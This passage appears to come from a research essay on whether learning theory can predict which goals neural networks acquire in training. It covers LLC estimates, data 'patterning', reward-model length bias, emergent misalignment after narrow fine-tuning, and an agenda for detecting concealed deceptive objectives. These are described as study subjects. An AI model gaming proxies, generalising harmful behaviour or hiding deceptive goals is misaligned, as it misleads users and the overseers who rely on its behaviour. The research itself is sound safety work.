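A follow-up experiment should fix its prediction and the rule for deciding which phase a mouse is in before training begins. Elliott and colleagues count a mouse as being in a phase when its policy's distance from the nearest example of that phase is less than 15% of the maximum. They found that lowering this cutoff could lengthen the measured time between the early and middle phases by up to 43%. Someone who predicts a 20% delay and picks the cutoff after training could probably find one that produces the predicted delay.

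The experiment should also change one setting at a time. Suppose a researcher halves α from 0.6 to 0.3 and keeps γ, the network and the learning rate the same. The regret of the middle policy also halves, so the formula predicts that the final policy will take a little more than twice as long to take over, provided the LLCs don't change. The unknown conversion between episodes and steps largely cancels in this comparison. The researcher should still measure the LLCs at both values of α, because otherwise they could always blame a failed prediction on a change in complexity.

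Even if this prediction came true, it would not favour singular learning theory over its rivals, because halving the share of conflicts also makes the switch come about twice as late in the kernel model of the coin and the arrow. Changing the batch size would be more informative. If the timing of each switch depends on the number of episodes, as in Elliott and colleagues' comparison between the two kinds of learning, doubling the batch should roughly halve the number of steps before each switch. In the kernel and growth equations, a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the same average gradient, so the number of steps should stay about the same.

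A good design also includes a change that should have no effect, such as moving the favoured corner from the top left to the bottom right. By symmetry, the regrets are exactly the same and the LLCs should be nearly the same, so the switches should come at the same times. If the switches shifted by as much as they did when α changed, the original result would be suspect. Another check is to set α to 1, which makes the cheese equally likely to be anywhere. Mice should then no longer go through phases of heading for one particular corner.

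The same applies to the coin agent, where the null change could be a mirror image of the whole game, with the coin always at the left end. A theory that attributes the proxy to the simplicity of moving in one direction should predict the same share of misgeneralising agents in both versions.

### How many runs it takes

Testing on more levels measures a single agent more accurately, but it doesn't show how often training produces agents like it. With 50,000 levels, the replicated coin agent's lead over its baseline is far too large to be chance, but another seed might have produced a different agent. A post about Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents, *Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning*, reports that retraining with only the seed changed can alter which object an agent prefers. The sample size for a claim about training is therefore the number of independently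 trained agents.

Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of coin agents will go right and another predicts 50%. A researcher could train 20 agents and decide beforehand that 15 or more going right will count in favour of the 80% theory. This would happen about 2% of the time if the true rate were 50%, and about 80% of the time if it were 80%. The test needs many more agents when the theories' predictions are closer together. The figures below assume a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

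| Rates to tell apart | Agents needed |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | about 20 |
| 80% and 70% | about 150 |
| 80% and 75% | about 560 |

Rare outcomes are even harder to measure. If a bad goal appears in 1% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. It therefore takes about 300 clean runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, or about 470 runs if one of them produces the bad goal. Bounding the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. Fifteen clean runs rule out only rates above 18%, so the middle phase could still occur in nearly a fifth of runs in the settings where Elliott and colleagues never saw it.

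Training this many small agents is feasible. A run in the cheese grid takes about three hours on one consumer graphics card, so 300 runs would take 900 hours. The coin agent needed about 30 hours per run on an older card, or 9,000 hours for 300 runs. Measuring complexity can take longer than training. Each LLC estimate in the cheese grid took about five hours, so estimates at 18 points in each of 25 runs would take about 2,250 hours, compared with 75 hours to train the agents. A researcher with limited computing time might therefore train many agents to measure how often each goal appears, and estimate the LLC for only a random sample of them.

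## Carrying the test to language models

The mouse in the cheese grid starts from random parameters, learns from a single reward and takes about three hours to train. A chatbot has already learned a wide range of behaviour from text before it receives any reward. It then goes through several kinds of training, and a full run costs too much to repeat hundreds of times.

### A prior that comes from text

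Pretraining teaches a model to continue documents in the voice of almost any character, honest or dishonest. Fine-tuning starts from this model, so the prior weight w in the odds formula depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers have to measure w on the pretrained model because they can't derive it from a calculation that assumes random starting parameters.

Post-training mixes several methods, such as imitation of written answers, reward from human ratings and reward from automatic checks. For a Bayesian learner the order of these stages wouldn't matter, because each stage multiplies the odds between two goals by the ratio of how well they fit that stage's data. If imitation favours the intended goal by 100 to 1 and reinforcement learning favours a proxy by 10 to 1, together they favour the intended goal by 10 to 1 in either order. Training with SGD can overwrite what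 a model learned earlier, so for a real model the order may matter. Training small models in both orders would show how well the Bayesian theories apply to training in several stages.

Showing that a bad goal appears in under 1% of runs takes about 300 runs in which it never appears. Pretraining a large model that many times would be too expensive, but 300 fine-tuning runs are feasible with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. However, fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model all share the same prior. If that model happened to pick up an unusually strong bad motive, all 300 runs might show it, while runs from another pretrained model might never show it. Testing a claim about pretraining therefore requires several pretrained models, which in practice have to be small.

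### Complexity while a transformer learns

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 and learned to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in its input. The researchers marked a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in what each network did.

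| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Predicted each token (a word or part of one) from the token before it |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Learned common short phrases and began using word position |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Formed attention heads that look at the previous token |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
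| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learned to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones |

Each model also had a fifth stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Training runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the clear boundaries that the LLC did.

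Hoogland and colleagues described finished training runs. They located the boundaries on the completed curve and then searched many measures for changes near those boundaries.

The LLC also fell during some stages, including the third stage of the language model and the long late stages of the regression model. The usual explanation based on the free energy formula, that lower loss can outweigh added complexity as data grows, covers only rises. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account as an open problem. In the regression model, the LLC fell while the network became less reliable on unusual inputs, so a drop in measured complexity does not indicate that a network will generalise well.

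At larger scale, the measurement itself is in doubt. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* compares the shape of the loss with a known mechanism in the language model Pythia-1B. The researchers first removed parts of the network and observed how its predictions changed, to identify the parts that match closing brackets to opening ones. They then measured how tightly the loss constrains each of 144 components at 154 points in training. Between neighbouring points, changes in a curvature measure and changes in a component's effect on the predictions had a median correlation of 0.51. Much of that came from a trend shared by the whole model, so the correlation is weak evidence about any single component.

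They also checked the standard LLC sampler. With the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the sampler close enough to the trained weights to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the prior. LLC estimates at this scale are therefore hard to interpret as facts about the solution that training found.

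### How a network responds to a change in its data

Researchers can't tell from a single complexity estimate which training examples favour one solution over another. To find this out, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed the concept of susceptibility from physics, where it measures how much a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In their work, the influence is a shift in the training data.

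Let φ be some property of the parameters, such as how much the loss rises when one attention head varies and everything else stays fixed. Let ⟨φ⟩ be its average over the posterior, and suppose that a fraction h of the training data comes from a new source. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, evaluated at h = 0

Nobody has to retrain the network to find it, because it equals a covariance under the original posterior:

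χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Suppose a sampler spends half its time at each of two parameter settings. At the first, φ is 0.1 above its average and ΔL is 0.2 above its average. At the second, both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance of φ and ΔL is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Adding the new data makes the first setting less probable because it has a higher loss on that data. The average of φ therefore falls, by about 0.02 with nβ = 100 and 1% new data.

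Baker and colleagues computed this for all 16 attention heads of a 3-million-parameter language model, one token at a time, and looked for the main patterns in the results. The largest pattern, which distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends, accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer. The second accounted for less than 2%, but it separated the heads that form the induction circuit from the others in all four training runs they examined.

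Wang, Hoogland and Murfet, three of the study's four authors, had already helped identify that circuit by other means, including measures of which tokens each head attends to, so finding it again is a useful check on the method. Copying repeated phrases is one of the most useful things a small language model learns, yet it barely shows up in the total. A structure that matters only in rare situations would be much harder to detect. Baker and colleagues add that nobody understands well how the sampler's settings affect the estimates.

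### Steering which rule a network learns

*Patterning* runs this calculation backwards. The researcher chooses a desired change in several properties, dμ, and solves for the change in the data that should produce it:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ

χ is now a table with a row for each property and a column for each training example. χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which picks out the smallest change in the data that reaches the target, if the response is linear.

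In the paper's most relevant experiment, a transformer judges whether strings of up to 40 brackets nest properly. The training set leaves out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network can therefore get a perfect score on the training set either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted strings are conflict tests, on which the nesting rule scores 100% and the counting rule scores zero.

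The researchers measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings, using trained networks that had clearly learned one rule or the other. Strings that would nest properly except for two extra closing brackets at the end did the most to raise the LLC of nesting networks relative to counting networks. Strings had the opposite effect if their numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two and closing brackets outnumbered opening ones for much of the string. Adding strings of the first type should therefore favour counting, and adding strings of the second type should favour nesting. The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

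| Training data | Predicted shift | Mean score on conflict tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | towards counting | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | towards nesting | 49.7% |

This meets several of the conditions for a real test. The two rules have the same training loss, the predictions came before the retraining, there were enough runs to see a shift, and both rules reject every string the researchers added. Both shifts went in the predicted direction.

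The explanation was less well supported. The "almost equal" strings should have raised the LLC of counting networks, but the LLC fell for all the networks, and most for the nesting ones. The researchers suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. A theory based on the strength of cues could also account for the result, though only after the fact. In an "almost equal" string, the counts are nearly the same, while closing brackets outnumber opening ones for a long stretch, so the cue for the nesting rule is easier to detect.

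The experiment's predictions covered the direction of change but not the share of networks that would learn each rule. The free energy formula shows why shares are much harder to predict. If the mean score is roughly the share of networks that learned nesting, the original odds were 2.2 to 1 in favour of counting. With 200,000 training examples and the constant terms ignored, a difference in λ of less than 0.07 is enough to produce those odds. A further change of about the same size would produce the shift to even odds. No current estimator is nearly that precise. The elimination of a rule is much easier to predict, because raising its λ by more than about one unit should make it extremely rare.

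The method also has practical limits. In another experiment in the paper, which sped up or suppressed the induction circuit, estimating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model. The bracket experiment needed trained examples of both solutions. Using the method against scheming would likewise require a scheming model to measure, or at least a convincing imitation of one.

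### A larger test on a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the technique to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores responses so that another model can learn from the scores. Many reward models learn to favour length and heavy formatting, which are proxies for quality. The benchmark RM-Bench includes easy pairs, where the better answer also has the flashier style, and hard pairs, where the worse answer does. The hard pairs are conflict tests, and the original model chose correctly on only 42.4% of them, compared with 87.6% of the easy ones.

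The researchers reweighted 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model. Over five seeds, accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on hard pairs, fell by 14.0 points on easy pairs, and hardly changed overall. A cruder reweighting by length alone did far worse. The first set of weights also reduced the bias in models of 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, and to some extent in a model from another family.

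Wang and colleagues did not predict the size of the improvement in advance. They tried several targets and strengths before choosing one, and they used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success. Accuracy rose by 36 points on hard chat questions but by only 0.3 points on hard coding questions. For safety questions that a model ought to answer, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44.1 points. They traced most of that damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with another training run. Finding the cause is useful, but with a reliable theory they could have predicted the problem before retraining.

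### Emergent misalignment as a test case

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment suits a test of goal-selection theories because at least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice could learn to give bad advice about money or about everything. Questions on other subjects are the conflict tests, because the two solutions lead to different answers there.

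The odds formula suggests one explanation. Suppose that pretraining gives a generally harmful adviser a weight of 1 in 1,000, and an adviser who is harmful only about money a weight of 1 in 100,000. Both fit the financial data equally well, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of the generally harmful adviser. If each example of good advice on another subject halves that adviser's fit, seven examples would make the adviser who is harmful only about money more likely. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them.

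Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how training, the starting model and the data affect the outcome. They used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4 and two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The training sets contained insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, car maintenance advice, and answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Other language models scored the responses from 0 to 100 for harmlessness and for alignment with human values.

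Broad misalignment generally got worse as the loss on the narrow training data fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss. To test whether a different learning-rate schedule could avoid this, the researchers fine-tuned one Qwen model on the financial data with several schedules and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the lower-loss run in such a pair scored at most about 2 points better for harmlessness and 1.5 for alignment, so the schedule made little difference at a given loss.

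That agrees with the volume hypothesis, under which the details of the optimiser are secondary. The support is weak, though, because the comparison covered one model and one data set, and all the runs may have ended up in the same region of parameter space.

The sample of questions mattered more than the schedule. On the 24 questions that researchers had used since the original discovery, the largest advantage was 16 or 17 points, and it shrank steadily on larger sets. Those 24 are eight questions in three formats, and the format affects the score. One Qwen model trained on insecure code averaged 83 for harmlessness when replying to "I feel bored" in plain form and nearly 100 when the prompt asked for a structured reply. Testing only one format would have led to a different conclusion about what the model had learned.

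The chemistry data complicate the explanation that harmful data teaches a model to play a villain. Training on the forum's most downvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, but so did training on its most upvoted answers to the same questions, though to a lesser degree. Since good chemistry answers can hardly teach a model to be a villain, part of the effect may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training. Predictions about harmful data should therefore be about the difference in misalignment between a model trained on it and one trained on a harmless control.

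Zhang and colleagues also recorded the starting model's internal activity as it processed each test question, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict the harmlessness score after fine-tuning from this activity. The statistical model explained between 22% and 52% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. This suggests that the starting model shapes where misalignment appears. But the statistical model was fitted to other scores from the same fine-tuned network, so nobody could have used it before the fine-tuning run.

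### What each theory would have had to predict

Zhang and colleagues didn't set out to test the theories covered earlier. Each theory could have produced a prediction from measurements of the starting model, for example:

| Theory | What to measure before fine-tuning | A prediction that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many LoRA settings that fit the financial data also give harmful answers elsewhere | The share of seeds that become broadly misaligned |
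| Singular learning theory | Loss and λ for a narrow solution and a broad one | How many examples of good advice on other subjects it takes to prevent the broad solution |
| Neural tangent kernel | The kernel between each training example and each test question | Which questions will get the most harmful answers |
| Growth equations | The initial strength of the narrow and broad patterns | When broad misalignment appears |

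For singular learning theory, suppose there are 5,000 training examples and the broad solution's λ is lower by 10. If each example of good advice on another subject adds one unit to the broad solution's loss, about 85 of them should remove its advantage. Researchers could bracket that number by adding 40 examples to some runs and 170 to others. To measure the narrow solution's λ, they would first need a model that had learned that solution.

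The kernel prediction looks the most practical to test. It gives a separate number for every question, so hundreds of questions provide a demanding test even with only a few fine-tuning runs. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support. They found that the more a test question's internal activity overlapped with that of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. In a middle layer, this relationship explained 84% of the variation on average, compared with 3% when they used random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The kernel prediction would also have to account for how shifts in internal activity lead to harmful answers.

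Growth equations most naturally predict when a model will learn a pattern. While the error is still large, a pattern grows exponentially, so making it ten times weaker at the start should delay it by a fixed number of steps, and making it a hundred times weaker should double that delay. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) makes a different prediction about timing. It cites Turner and colleagues, who found that models learn the internal directions behind misalignment within a narrow window of training. The paper predicts that the misbehaviour will appear after the gradient's size peaks, with a delay that grows with the logarithm of the model's capability and depends on the size of the LoRA adapter. The framework is speculative, and testing the prediction would require a numerical measure of capability, but the paper names results that would count against it.

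### A general theory of training

These predictions depend on a theory that still works on large networks. Simon and colleagues argue that one is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. They want it to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that simple experiments can check. They also hope it will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety.

Their case rests partly on settings that theorists can solve exactly, such as deep linear networks and kernel regression, and on limits such as infinite width. It also rests on regularities in real networks. The loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. The sharpness of the loss tends to rise until gradient descent is barely stable. With suitable scaling, the best learning rate for a narrow network also works for a much wider one, so engineers can tune a small model and reuse its settings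 on a large one. Different networks often develop similar internal representations.

Much of this explains facts that experimenters had already found, and Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice.

The bigger difficulty for goal-selection arguments is that learning mechanics mainly describes coarse averages, and a learned goal may barely affect them. If a proxy raises the loss by one unit on one training example in a million, the average loss rises by 0.000001. When the loss is about 2, a scaling law accurate to 1% can be off by 0.02, which is 20,000 times as much. Simon and colleagues leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability research, and compare the two fields to physics and biology. A theory of goals would need to connect the two, because it has to predict which mechanism training will produce.

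Applying the test to language models would also require a better theory of data. The calculation with the coin and the arrow used the strength of each cue and the share of cases in which the cues conflict. Nobody has these numbers for being honest and merely seeming honest in the text and feedback that train a chatbot. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data have resisted simple description. The lack of a theory of data is probably the larger gap for predicting goals, because even a perfect equation for SGD would need cue strengths and conflict rates as inputs.

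### Open questions about deceptive goals

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes much work still to be done. Its open questions include how likely language models are to develop deceptive tendencies, which choices of optimiser or architecture make training more likely to produce helpful or deceptive behaviour, and whether LLC estimates during pretraining or fine-tuning can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. It also describes most current explanations of failures outside the training distribution as "post-hoc stories".

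One of its questions is whether researchers can use susceptibilities to find the change in training data that would produce a chosen change in behaviour. The work on reward models is a partial answer, for a bias that researchers could already measure and had thousands of conflict tests for.

AISI knows of no earlier work on some other questions. One is how fast further fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety constraints, and whether theory can put an upper limit on that rate. Researchers could test such a limit on Zhang and colleagues' curves of alignment against training loss. Another is whether training passes through distinct phases with different internal objectives, and whether researchers could reconstruct those objectives from saved checkpoints, gradients and data.

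The agenda also includes developing a deceptive-goal indicator, a measurable statistic that accompanies any objective a model is concealing, and scaling laws that forecast when that statistic will spike. To calibrate the indicator, researchers would need models whose concealed objectives they already knew. They can train such models deliberately, but an indicator that works on planted goals could miss goals that arise unintentionally.
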